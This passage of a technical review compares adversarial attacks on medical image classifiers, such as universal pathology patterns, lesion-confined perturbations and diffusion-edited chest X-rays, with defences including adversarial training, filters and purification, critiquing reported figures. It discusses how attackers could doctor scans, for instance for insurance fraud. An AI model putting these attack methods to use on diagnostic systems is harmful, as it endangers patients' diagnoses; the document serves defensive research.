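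Stomach cancer was harder to classify even without an attack, with a clean AUC of 0.782, and had about a fifth as many training patients. The attack reduced the undefended ResNet's AUC to 0.000, meaning every tumour of one type scored below every tumour of the other. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.595, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The small training set is a plausible reason for the difference, since robust learning can require more images, but the stomach task may instead depend on fainter features.

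### How much protection the transformer gives

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend vision transformers for pathology because they resist attacks without special training, and call them "orders of magnitude more robust". The advantage is smaller in their own attack success rates, measured on 450 kidney image tiles. At the three small budgets, PGD succeeded 3.5 to 6.5 times as often against the ResNet as against the transformer. The largest ratio for any gradient or query attack was about ten.

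The kidney AUCs also suggest a different recommendation, which is to adversarially train the ResNet rather than switch to a transformer. Under the strongest small-budget attack, the adversarially trained ResNet had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.827 for the undefended transformer and 0.906 for the adversarially trained transformer. Changing the architecture is easier than adversarial training, but it protected kidney diagnoses less. On stomach slides, the adversarially trained transformer was ahead at the two larger budgets.

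The transformer's advantage over the ResNet seems real at these budgets. Its gradients were consistently smaller, which by itself could mean they were masked. But Square, an attack that uses no gradients, succeeded on 3.1% of tiles against the transformer and 24.0% against the ResNet at a budget of 0.0015. The researchers also tested BiT, a larger convolutional network with more pretraining. AutoAttack succeeded against it more often than against the ResNet at all three small budgets, so size and pretraining probably do not explain the transformer's resistance.

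The attack success rates the researchers report only partly support their claim that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack a classifier will face. With the change to each pixel limited to 0.0015, training the ResNet on PGD images cut AutoAttack's success rate from 48.7% to 6.9%, and the rates for FGSM, Square and FAB fell just as sharply. All of these attacks obey the same per-pixel limit. AdvDrop instead removes fine detail from the image, and at its strongest setting its success rate against the ResNet rose from 55.8% to 75.8% after training. A developer therefore needs to anticipate the kind of change an attack makes to the image, but not its exact algorithm.

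### Why the two studies look so different

Adversarial training appears to nearly solve the problem in the kidney results, but at a budget of 8/255 it often appears to leave a classifier no better than guessing. That budget, about 0.031, is the largest used for the retinal photographs and X-rays, and it is about 21 times the largest in the kidney table, 0.0015. Even the smallest budget that Dong and colleagues used, 1/255, is 2.6 times the largest in the kidney table.

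The studies largely agree when their attack budgets are most similar. On chest X-rays, the network trained at 8/255 lost 0.043 of its AUC under attack at 1/255. At 0.38/255, the kidney network lost 0.022 and the stomach network lost 0.159. All three undefended networks had AUCs below 0.5 under attack, so adversarial training helped substantially.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also attacked the kidney tiles with a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), 67 times the budget used in training. Their observer study found that people begin to notice perturbations near this size. PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles with the ordinary ResNet and 72.4% with the adversarially trained one. For the transformer, the rates were almost equal, at 60.9% and 60.7%. Only BiT still benefited from adversarial training.

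These success rates probably understate what an attacker could do with a budget of 0.1. AutoAttack succeeded less often than plain PGD against both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet, and a 64% success rate against an undefended network is low when other medical classifiers fall to zero accuracy at a third of that budget. A better attack would raise the rates and might reveal a difference between the two networks, so the equal rates show only that adversarial training gave no visible benefit in this test.

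The relevant attack budget depends on where the attacker can intervene. A budget of 0.0015 is about 0.38 of a brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every pixel back to its original value. An attack this small works only if someone can alter the pixel values after the software opens the file and before the classifier receives them, and a person with that much access could probably change the diagnosis directly. A clinic that submits doctored images to an insurer has to use changes of at least 1/255, or one brightness level.

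The slide study has no results between 0.0015 and 0.1, so it does not show how its trained networks would handle a change of 1/255, the smallest that an 8-bit file can store. The X-ray results suggest that a network trained at a larger budget would keep much of its performance at 1/255 and 2/255. The kidney classifier might not keep its clean AUC of 0.954 after such training, because a budget of 8/255 may alter visible texture that a budget of 0.0015 leaves almost entirely intact.

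## Attacks designed for medical images and how the defences fare against them

Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 aims to protect a classifier from every change that moves no pixel by more than 8/255, regardless of the change's location or appearance. A new attack within that limit may be harder to spot or may transfer better, but it can't do more damage to a given network than the worst perturbation within the limit. Filters and purifiers instead rely on the perturbation looking unlike anatomy. Attacks designed for medical images challenge the assumptions that perturbations are small and look unlike anatomy. Some make small changes that are smooth or confined to the lesion, while others redraw the scan and make larger changes.

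### Small changes that look less like noise

PGD perturbations tend to look like grain. The stabilised medical attack, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, searches for smoother ones. According to Dong and colleagues, its objective has one term that rewards a large gap between the classifier's output and the correct diagnosis, and another that penalises high-variance perturbations to keep the search from getting stuck on pixel-by-pixel noise.

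Smooth perturbations pass through median, Gaussian and bilateral filters, so the stabilised attack should be a hard test for them. Dong and colleagues give no results for a filter or a purifier against it, but they include it in their benchmark of adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on retinal photographs from Messidor, under white-box attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Two classes, PGD | Two classes, stabilised attack | Four grades, PGD | Four grades, stabilised attack |
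|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 43.3% | 42.3% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| TRADES | 25.8% | 26.0% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| MART | 49.2% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 36.4% |

Smoothing the perturbation barely helps the attacker against the adversarially trained networks. With 240 test photographs, one percentage point is about two images, so only TRADES on the four-grade task shows a gap of more than a few images. This result is expected, because the min–max objective already covers smooth perturbations within the budget. The scores are still no better than those from always predicting the most common class.

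The stabilised attack did better than PGD against undefended networks at small budgets. At 1/255 it cut two-class accuracy from 71.3% to 14.6%, compared with 21.3% for PGD, but took 36 seconds instead of 23. As a transfer attack at 8/255, it cut the standard network's four-grade accuracy to 12.6%, compared with 18.7% for PGD, but it was weaker than PGD on two classes, where it left accuracy at 17.9% and PGD left it at 10.4%.

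An attack designed only to cause a wrong classification can push the values inside the network far outside the range that clean scans produce, and a detector can look for this. To make attacked images harder to detect, Yao and colleagues (2021) proposed a hierarchical feature constraint, which keeps these values close to those of clean images. An attacker can add it to an existing attack such as PGD.

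This attack could weaken any defence that relies on attacked images having unusual features. A hospital that sends only suspicious images through the adversarial layers of a dual-normalisation network would miss the attacked ones, and CLIPure, which adjusts features towards more typical values, might find little to adjust. Adversarial training does not rely on unusual features, so the constraint should not weaken it at the same budget. This prediction is based only on the objective, because Dong and colleagues report no defence results for this attack.

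### Perturbations confined to the lesion

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, change only the pixels of the lesion. One network, a U-Net, outlines the lesion and a second network generates a perturbation for that area. They trained the second network on a substitute classifier with a loss that has three parts:

L = −L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 · L_LBP

L_adv is the substitute classifier's error. L_CAM measures how much the attack changes the map of image regions that support the diagnosis. Disturbing this map is meant to help the attack transfer to other classifiers, which tend to rely on similar regions. L_LBP measures the damage to local texture by comparing local binary patterns, which record which of each pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright as the pixel itself.

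The texture term may also help the attack get past filters, although Li and colleagues designed it for concealment. A fine checkerboard on flat tissue changes which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter almost everywhere, so the term penalises this pattern heavily. Brightening the whole lesion evenly changes none of these comparisons. The term therefore pushes the attack away from the kind of noise that a Gaussian filter removes best.

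Confining the perturbation to the lesion reduces how far an attacker can move the classifier's score at a given budget. In the linear example, a mole that fills a fifth of the image has about 10,000 pixels, so a budget of 1/255 can move the score by 0.39 instead of 1.97. For a 10×10-pixel lesion, the same budget can move it by only 0.004. A lesion-focused attack therefore needs a large lesion, a large budget or a classifier that gives the lesion far more weight than its surroundings.

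Li and colleagues tested transfer between four convolutional networks and to an ensemble of them. The table gives the average success rates over all 16 combinations of substitute and target.

| Images | PGD | Stabilised attack | LatAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 23% | 20% | 55% |
| Skin, two classes | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| Retina, five grades | 79% | 83% | 90% |

LatAtk's large advantage on seven skin classes almost disappears with two. VMI-FGSM, a transfer attack that averaged 39% on the seven classes, has the same 57.81% success rate against ResNet-50 with each of three different substitute networks. Its rates against DenseNet and Inception also repeat to two decimal places. Different substitutes should give different perturbations, so VMI-FGSM, which came closest to LatAtk on that task, may not have run as intended.

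Li and colleagues did not test any defence and left adversarial training to future work. Whether existing adversarial training should cover LatAtk depends on the attack's budget, which the paper gives as 0.01 in its general settings and 0.1 in its comparison of attacks. Training at 8/255 (0.031) is meant to make a network resist perturbations of 0.01 anywhere in the image, including in the lesion. A budget of 0.1 is more than three times the training limit.

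### One pattern for every patient

In the linear example, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same pattern works for every patient. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, but often so little that a shared pattern still works. An attacker can compute this universal pattern once and then add it to any scan, without seeing the scan beforehand or accessing the classifier again.

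Hirano and colleagues (2021) made adversarial patterns for retinal OCT scans, chest X-rays and skin images. In their survey, Dong and colleagues report that patterns meant to cause any wrong answer transferred better than patterns aimed at one chosen diagnosis. They give no figures for a defence against these patterns.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, applied the idea to foundation models. These are large networks, pretrained on huge collections of slides, that turn a patch of tissue into a list of numbers. Developers then train a small classifier on those numbers for each task, so damage to the numbers affects every task at once. If f(x) is the list for patch x, the attacker looks for a pattern p that makes the clean and attacked lists as different as possible:

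min over p, with every |pᵢ| ≤ 20/255, of the average of cos(f(x), f(x + p))

At each step, the procedure applies a random half of the pattern's small tiles and blocks the gradient through the network's attention layers. Both measures keep the pattern from depending too much on the model used to compute it. Building a pattern from 900 patches took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

The pattern in the table came from one model, UNI2-h, and images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Wang and colleagues used six tumour types from TCGA, a public cancer archive. LC25000 contains lung and colon tissue.

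| Model | Design | Test images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Transformer | Colorectal | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Transformer | Colorectal | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Transformer | Colorectal | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Convolutional | TCGA | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| CSCO | Convolutional | TCGA | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| KimiaNet | Convolutional | LC25000 | 92.8% | 46.9% |
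| CSCO | Convolutional | LC25000 | 83.1% | 20.0% |

On the TCGA images, the seven transformer models lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points of accuracy, even though no TCGA images were used to build the pattern. Random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. Perturbations made for individual patches reduced accuracy on those patches from 97.4% to zero, but when Wang's team added them to new patches, accuracy was still 95.0%.

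These results are worrying for a hospital that keeps its model's parameters secret, because the attacker needs only a different public model. But the test conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. The budget of 20/255 is two and a half times the largest in the retinal benchmark. The pattern also lay exactly over each 224×224 patch, whereas an attacker who alters a stored slide would have to know where the hospital's software will cut it into patches.

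Whole-slide diagnosis also suffered less than patch classification. Wang and colleagues built a pattern to attack the image encoder of SlideChat, which answers questions about slides, and added it to every patch. Accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but accuracy over all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The overall figure doesn't support their conclusion that the damage accumulates as the system combines patches, and a system that was right only about half the time before the attack is a poor test of it.

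### The claim that vision transformers are inherently robust

The pathology pattern seems to contradict Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, who recommended vision transformers in 2022 because they resist attacks without special training. The difference in budgets explains most of the disagreement. The transformer's clear advantage in the 2022 study was at budgets up to 0.0015, and the pattern's budget of 20/255 is 52 times as large. In the same study, at a budget of 0.1, which is closer to the pattern's, PGD succeeded about as often against the transformer as against the ResNet. Transformers may well be harder to fool with extremely small changes, but a precomputed pattern can reduce them to near-guessing, so "inherently robust" is too strong a description.

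The new results don't show that convolutional networks are safer either. KimiaNet and CSCO lost 30 and 39 points on TCGA, within the range for the transformers, even though the pattern came from a transformer. A fair comparison would also need a pattern built on a convolutional network and tested on both types of network.

Curl and colleagues report higher attack success rates against transformers than against convolutional networks on all four of their medical data sets. Attacks transferred between transformers 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. This is weak evidence, since none of their models was trained on medical images. The 100% attack success rate against transformers on chest X-rays could also arise if the models had misclassified every clean X-ray.

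### Filters and other defences against the pathology pattern

To counter the pathology pattern, Wang and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad structure, in front of all seven foundation models. The filter restored most of the lost accuracy. They then rebuilt the pattern to account for the filter, and accuracy fell sharply again for the model used to build the pattern and substantially for the other six. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without exact figures.

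The averaging filter in the linear example had the same weakness. The pathology experiment also showed that the attack can transfer between models, because the attacker needed the filter and one foundation model but not the model that the hospital used.

The filter would have been unacceptable even without the second attack, because it removes too much fine detail. Wang's team tried three strengths and calculated that they lowered the microscope's effective numerical aperture, which determines how fine a detail it can resolve, to between 0.123 and 0.025. By a rough calculation from the patch size, the mildest setting removes any repeating detail finer than about 4.5 micrometres and the strongest any finer than about 22 micrometres, which is wider than most cell nuclei. A classifier can still distinguish fat, muscle and mucus because they differ in their broad appearance. But grading a tumour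 often depends on the shape of its nuclei, so the recovered accuracy on tissue types is weak evidence that a filtered slide is still fit for diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues only suggest adversarial training, proposing to use their patterns as training examples. They did test robustness tokens, extra learned inputs that developers add to a transformer to stabilise its features. The tokens barely affected clean accuracy, but they failed against the pattern:

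| Model | Accuracy with the pattern, no tokens | Accuracy with the pattern and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 48.7% | 10.0% |

The attack did not take the tokens into account. A defence that makes a model much worse against an attacker who ignores it is unlikely to do well against one who targets it. The result is also a bad sign for light modifications of foundation models in general, but it doesn't show how well full adversarial training would work, since that changes the model's own parameters.

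Detection looked more promising. A small network trained to recognise such patterns caught 99.7% of attacked patches and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On a clean slide of 10,000 patches, it would raise about 130 false alarms and a larger detector about 48, so a hospital would have to judge the slide by the share of flagged patches. Wang and colleagues don't report an attack designed to evade either detector.

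A fixed pattern has another weakness that they did not explore. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern to 10,000 patches of a slide, and the brightness of a given pixel typically varies by 50 levels from patch to patch. Averaging the patches cancels most of the variation in the tissue and leaves an error of about half a level (50/√10,000), whereas the pattern reaches 20 levels. A hospital could estimate the pattern this way and subtract it. The attacker could respond by using many different patterns, each on too few patches to average.

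Generative purification is untested against this pattern and may not work well. The pattern contains dark spots that resemble scattered cell nuclei, probably because every pathology model learns to use nuclei as a feature. A diffusion model trained on tissue may reconstruct the spots as real nuclei and sharpen them. It might still remove the pattern's visible grid lines, which follow the boundaries of the transformer's image tiles and look like nothing in tissue.

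### Changes to the content of the scan

An attacker who can alter a scan freely can change each pixel by any amount, as long as the result looks like something a scanner might have produced.

The mildest attacks change an image's brightness. Many scanners leave a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image. In their survey, Dong and colleagues list a 2021 attack that chooses a bias field for chest X-rays that makes the classifier fail, and a 2020 attack that does something similar with the exposure of retinal photographs. Byra and colleagues (2020) altered the settings that an ultrasound machine uses to turn raw echoes into an image, rather than editing the pixels directly. They used the classifier's outputs to guide their search for settings. The survey gives no defence results for any of these attacks.

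A GAN can go further and add a tumour to a scan or remove one. Zhou and colleagues (2021) built two GANs, working at different resolutions, that produce plausible mammograms leading to a wrong cancer diagnosis. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could train such a model on mammograms from elsewhere, since hospitals everywhere make them. Removing a tumour goes beyond an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the image no longer shows what the patient has. A classifier that answers "no cancer" has then classified the image correctly, even though the patient has cancer.

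*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) changes findings in a radiologist's report, then uses a diffusion model to generate an entirely new chest X-ray from the altered text. It either swaps one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease or adds a second disease. The attack succeeded on an average of 80.1% of images across seven classifiers.

That figure overstates the danger. When CoRPA added a disease, it counted an attack as successful unless the classifier's top two answers were the two diseases, and 88.2% of these images met that criterion. Ranking both diseases on top is a demanding standard for networks trained to choose a single diagnosis. When the disease stayed the same, the success rate was 47.3%, and some of those errors must come from the classifiers' ordinary mistakes and unfamiliarity with generated X-rays. The method is more useful as a test of how classifiers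 handle unusual combinations of findings than as a model of fraud, because an insurer could detect a generated X-ray as easily as a swapped scan.

### A diffusion attack that keeps the patient's anatomy

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, start from the patient's own X-ray. The attack works as follows:

1. Compress the X-ray with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, and add noise.
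2. Remove the noise under the guidance of the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word.
3. Decode the result into an image and pass it to the classifier.
4. Adjust the network that interprets the prompt so that the classifier's error grows, then repeat.

The attacker changes only the meaning of the image generator's prompt, without editing pixels directly or altering the generator or the classifier. The AUC of classifiers covering 15 labels fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49.

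Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack is stronger than pixel attacks, but the pixel attacks in their comparison were surprisingly weak. PGD lowered one network's AUC for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, only from 0.756 to 0.745. In the adversarial training benchmark, PGD at just 1/255 pushed an undefended X-ray classifier's AUC far below 0.5. The paper does not give the pixel attacks' budgets, so readers cannot tell whether the budgets were too small or the attacks themselves failed.

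The experiment could also make the diffusion attack look stronger than it is. The method keeps successful adversarial images for evaluation, so the AUC would be lower if failures were left out. The experiment also has no control in which X-rays go through the image generator with an ordinary prompt, so some of the damage may come from compressing and redrawing the X-ray. The clinician who compared the images found a changed diagnosis in about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, and in those the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

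The paper is still valuable because it tests defences. The results below appear to be for its EfficientNet classifier, which had an AUC of 0.799 on clean X-rays. The last two rows are for training sets with 50% and 75% adversarial images.

| Defence | AUC under PGD | AUC under the diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.533 | 0.465 |
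| Adversarial training, 50% | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% | 0.599 | 0.536 |

The filters made hardly any difference to the diffusion attack. Adversarial training helped more, but an AUC of 0.536 is still close to guessing, even though the training set included images made by this attack. Pal and colleagues added ready-made adversarial images to the training set. The standard procedure, which creates new ones at every training step, might work better, but it would have to run the diffusion model inside the training loop. They also don't say whether they generated new attacks on the retrained classifier. If they reused images made for the original one, the attack didn't take the defence into account, and the AUC against an attack that did would probably be lower.

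### Why small-budget training and purification miss changes in content

A bias field can look harmless and still exceed the training budget. Suppose an attacker darkens the left edge of an X-ray by 10%, brightens the right edge by 10% and varies the change evenly in between. A pixel near the right edge with a brightness of 0.6 rises to 0.66, a change of about 15/255. This is almost twice the largest budget in the retinal benchmark, though the anatomy is the same. Moving the edge of a rib by one pixel can change pixels along the edge by even more. Adversarial training at 8/255 does not search over such images, so any protection it gives against them is incidental.

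Training on pixel attacks can make a classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of change, as it did for AdvDrop in the kidney-slide study. A much larger perturbation budget would leave the network unable to detect faint lesions. Training on the changes themselves, such as random and worst-case bias fields, is more promising. A smooth field has only a few adjustable numbers, so searching for the worst one is far easier than searching over 50,176 pixels. Redrawn lesions can't be described with so few numbers.

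Filters remove little of a bias field. A 3×3 filter acts on differences between neighbouring pixels, and in the example the field changes those differences by less than 0.2/255. JPEG compression also preserves gradual changes across the image.

Unlike a filter, a diffusion purifier could in principle remove any kind of change, but it removes only what is unusual among clean scans. As the one-feature example showed, it largely keeps changes along directions in which patients vary widely. Nothing in PGD favours such directions. Exposure, however, differs between patients and machines, and an image generator is designed to vary a scan in the ways that real scans vary, so most of a change made by either means would survive purification. Defense-GAN has the same difficulty removing a change if its generator can produce the altered image.

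A purifier may find nothing to remove from the images made by Pal and colleagues, but this is not certain. They used a general image generator, which may leave traces that a purifier trained only on X-rays would detect. Purification would also add new noise and remove it without the adversarial prompt, which could disturb a finely tuned change. More noise would disturb it further but would also erase real lesions.

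A defence that uses only the image cannot restore a tumour that someone has skilfully painted out, because the image no longer contains the evidence. The remedy is to compare the image with a trusted original. Wang and colleagues suggest rescanning the glass slide when a detector raises an alarm. If the new scan passes the detector, the tampering happened in the computer system. If it fails, scanning a reference slide known to be clean can show whether the fault lies with the scanner or the patient's slide. Radiology has no slide to rescan, so a hospital would need a protected copy of the file as it left the scanner.

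### Tested and untested combinations

An empty cell in the table means that none of the works named above reports a result, though someone may still have run the test.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Denoising pre-processing | Generative purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised attack, retinal photographs, two classes, 8/255 | Accuracy 26–49%, from 0% undefended | | |
| Feature constraint (Yao) | | | |
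| LatAtk | | | |
| Universal patterns (Hirano) | | | |
| Pathology pattern, 20/255 | | Low-pass filter restored most accuracy, then failed against a pattern built for it | |
| Bias fields, exposure, ultrasound settings | | | |
| GAN-made medical images | Label leakage inflated the scores | | |
| CoRPA | | | |
| Text-guided diffusion, chest X-rays | AUC 0.494–0.536, from 0.444 undefended | AUC 0.458–0.465, from 0.444 undefended | |

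The label leakage is the problem described earlier, in which a network learns to read the correct diagnosis from the traces of the attack.

The purification column is empty, which is a serious gap for the defence that did best on clean lymph-node patches. Pathology would need the least computing time to start filling it, because a purifier for tissue patches and the universal pattern are both quick to build. A team could first add the existing pattern to tissue patches and purify them, then build a second pattern through the purifier, as Wang and colleagues did with their filter. The second pattern would take longer because every step passes through the diffusion model, but the attacker has to build it only once for all patients.

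## What the defences cost on clean images

A defence affects every patient whose image goes through the classifier, even if nobody has altered the image. A hospital therefore bears any loss of accuracy on clean images every day, while the benefit depends on how often somebody attacks.

### Chest X-rays, knee scans and lung CT

Han and colleagues measured the drop in performance on clean images for three image types. For each type, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with dual batch normalisation, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. They trained the chest networks on 191,027 X-rays. The knee data were 3,081 MRI slices showing an intact, partly injured or ruptured ligament, and the lung data were 6,691 small patches from 888 CT scans.

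Standard adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on knee MRI and lung CT, and the drop was smaller on the large X-ray set. When Han and colleagues used dual batch normalisation, they found no significant difference from the normally trained network on any of the three data sets. They conclude that adversarially trained networks can be as accurate as normally trained ones if the data set is large and the normalisation layers are separate.

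To test the effect of data size directly, they retrained the chest networks on random subsets of 1% (1,910 X-rays) and 10% (19,103). The dual network's AUC rose with more data for most findings. But with ordinary adversarial training, which uses a single set of normalisation layers, the AUC for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung was about the same with all the X-rays as with 10%. This is a reason to doubt that data size explains the whole gap between the X-rays and the smaller sets.

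Pneumonia was the exception for both kinds of adversarial training. Both gave less accurate and less stable results than the ordinary network, perhaps partly because the training set had few pneumonia cases. The small test set of 202 X-rays may also have contributed. At CheXpert's overall rate of 2.4%, only about five would show pneumonia, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.2.

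The small test set also weakens the finding of "no significant difference". Suppose that 30 of the 202 X-rays show a given disease and that each network has an AUC of about 0.85. Each AUC then has a standard error of about 0.045, by a standard formula. Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only at P < 0.001. Even if the two networks' errors were closely correlated (0.8), their AUCs would have to differ by about 0.09 to reach that threshold. The dual network's AUC could therefore have been several hundredths lower without the difference counting as significant.

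Han and colleagues' external test is more informative than their internal one because it used 22,433 X-rays from another institution, 111 times as many. The dual network beat ordinary adversarial training and nearly matched the ordinary network, but it was slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. On the internal test, it had done best on an enlarged heart. Han and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences in brightness between the two collections and to robust learning's need for more data. Brightness can't be the full explanation, because the same differences affected the ordinary network too.

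These figures may also describe a classifier with little protection, since the preserved accuracy probably comes from the clean normalisation layers, which attacks can still fool. In the kidney-slide study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, dual batch normalisation had a lower clean AUC (0.946) than ordinary adversarial training (0.954) or no defence (0.960), though none of these differences is large compared with the variation between training runs.

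### Losses from adversarial training across studies

The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes adversarial training as often trading overall accuracy for robustness. This matches the theorem on data where robustness and accuracy conflict, but the measured effect on medical images ranges from a large loss of accuracy to a small gain. The slide results in the table come from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, and the rest come from the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Adversarial training used PGD images in every case.

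| Images and task | Network | Training set | Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney slides, three types | ResNet | 897 patients | 0.38/255 | AUC 0.960 | AUC 0.954 | −0.006 |
| Kidney slides, three types | Transformer | 897 patients | 0.38/255 | AUC 0.958 | AUC 0.938 | −0.020 |
| Stomach slides, two types | ResNet | 191 patients | 0.38/255 | AUC 0.782 | AUC 0.754 | −0.028 |
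| Stomach slides, two types | Transformer | 191 patients | 0.38/255 | AUC 0.768 | AUC 0.737 | −0.031 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | ResNet-18 | 8,000 images | 4/255 | AUC 0.710 | AUC 0.736 | +0.026 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | ResNet-18 | 8,000 images | 8/255 | AUC 0.710 | AUC 0.714 | +0.004 |
| Retina, two classes | ResNet-18 | 960 images | 8/255 | 71.3% | 58.8% | −12.5 points |
| Retina, four grades | ResNet-18 | 960 images | 8/255 | 50.0% | 46.7% | −3.3 points |
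| Retina, four grades | Wide-ResNet | 960 images | 8/255 | 63.7% | 57.9% | −5.8 points |
| Skin, two classes | ResNet-18 | 2,000 images | 8/255 | 64.9% | 61.2% | −3.7 points |
| Skin, three classes | ResNet-18 | 2,000 images | 8/255 | 60.0% | 52.0% | −8.0 points |

Changes in accuracy and AUC are not on the same scale, and a small drop can remove most of a weak classifier's advantage over always giving the same answer. On the four retinal grades, always answering "no retinopathy" gives 45.5% accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 beat that by 4.5 points and the adversarially trained one by 1.2, so the loss of 3.3 points removed nearly three quarters of the advantage. That loss is also only eight of the 240 test photographs, which could be chance. The loss of 12.5 points on two classes is 30 photographs, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

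Budget alone does not determine the loss. At 8/255, the chest network lost nothing, while the two-class retinal network lost 12.5 points. The two chest rows are the only pair that differs only in budget, and the smaller budget gave a clean AUC that was 0.022 higher. This fits the expectation that a larger budget erases more of the faint evidence in an image, but one pair of results is weak support.

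On the slides, more training data seems to reduce the performance lost on clean images. At the same budget, the ResNet lost 0.006 on kidney cancer, with 897 training patients, and 0.028 on stomach cancer, with 191. But the stomach task was also harder, and nobody has trained the kidney network on 191 patients to separate the two explanations. The network's design also matters, since the transformer lost more than the ResNet on the same kidney slides.

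The gain on chest X-rays is surprising for a set of only 8,000 images. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the similarity of anatomy and background in medical images, which lets small perturbations act as extra training examples. That similarity does not seem to be enough, because retinal photographs also look alike and the retinal networks did not gain. The chest network's weak starting point may matter more. Without adversarial training its AUC was 0.710, whereas the undefended classifiers of Pal and colleagues reached 0.78 to 0.83 on 15 chest labels, so extra regularisation had plenty of room to help.

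*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared X-rays and ultrasound on the same three diagnoses: COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy on X-rays (about 5,100 training images), but it did on ultrasound (about 2,500 frames). The perturbation budgets used in training were 2 for X-rays and 0.3 for ultrasound. If these are ℓ2 distances, as their sizes suggest, they amount to about 2.3/255 and 0.3/255 per pixel on grey images. In that case, the larger loss came with the smaller budget, which again counts against budget as the main cause.

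The ultrasound frames came from only 195 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If some frames of a video went into training and others into the test set, the ordinary network could score well by recognising the patient. The same could have happened with Han and colleagues' knee slices, which they split at random although many came from the same scan. Adversarial training might suppress the fine texture that makes such recognition possible. Part of the apparent loss on small data sets would then only correct an inflated score. Testing this would require splitting the images by patient and retraining all the networks.

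Tuning is another uncontrolled factor. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings for the ordinary network and kept them for the robust ones, which simplifies the comparison but favours the ordinary network. Ankile and colleagues, by contrast, searched widely for good settings on lymph-node patches, and every increase in robust accuracy came with a fall in clean accuracy. Since a few cancerous pixels decide the label of a patch, this is the best medical evidence that the task itself can force a trade-off.

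An experiment to separate the causes would draw subsets of several sizes from one large data set, sampling by patient, and train on each subset at several budgets. Repeating it for an obvious finding and a faint one would show the effect of task difficulty. Han and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, but only at one budget. Until someone runs the full experiment, a developer can't predict the loss for a new task from the budget or the number of images and has to measure it.

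Changing the training loss may reduce the cost. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose

CE(p(x′), y) + λ · JSD(p(x), p(g(x)), p(x′))

where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and g(x) a copy with random changes, for example in contrast. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. The method kept clean accuracy on X-rays and mammograms and lost a little on ultrasound. On X-rays, ordinary adversarial training was still 3 to 5 points more accurate under strong attacks, so the developer gives up some robustness in return.

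### Losses from filters and diffusion noise

Many tests of filters don't report performance on clean images, which a hospital would need to know first. Pal and colleagues, for example, report the AUC with smoothing, JPEG compression and adversarial training only for attacked X-rays. Where clean results exist, the loss can be substantial. One chest network lost about 8 points with MedRDF's noise and median filter, and a loss of up to 17 points was considered acceptable for the multiscale skin method.

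The damage a filter does to a clean image depends on the filter's strength and the size of the finding. A 3×3 median filter erases a bright spot two pixels wide, a 5×5 filter erases one three pixels wide, and a 7×7 filter erases one four pixels wide. If a chest X-ray 35 cm wide has been shrunk to 224 pixels, these spots are about 3, 5 and 6 mm across. A larger window removes coarser perturbations, but at this resolution it also erases larger nodules.

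Researchers have measured the clean accuracy of diffusion purifiers at several noise levels, but on everyday photographs rather than medical images. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists DiffPure at 91.4% with little noise and 89.2% at t* = 0.1, where noise makes up about 10% of the variance. The paper gives the lower level as 0.0075, probably a misprint for the 0.075 that DiffPure's developers used. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), clean accuracy falls to 72.9% at t* = 0.3, which is about 60% noise on the usual schedule. At 0.4, the purified image begins to drift away from its original class. These figures come from different experiments, but *ADBM* (2024) confirmed on CIFAR-10 alone that clean accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, as DiffPure's developers had found.

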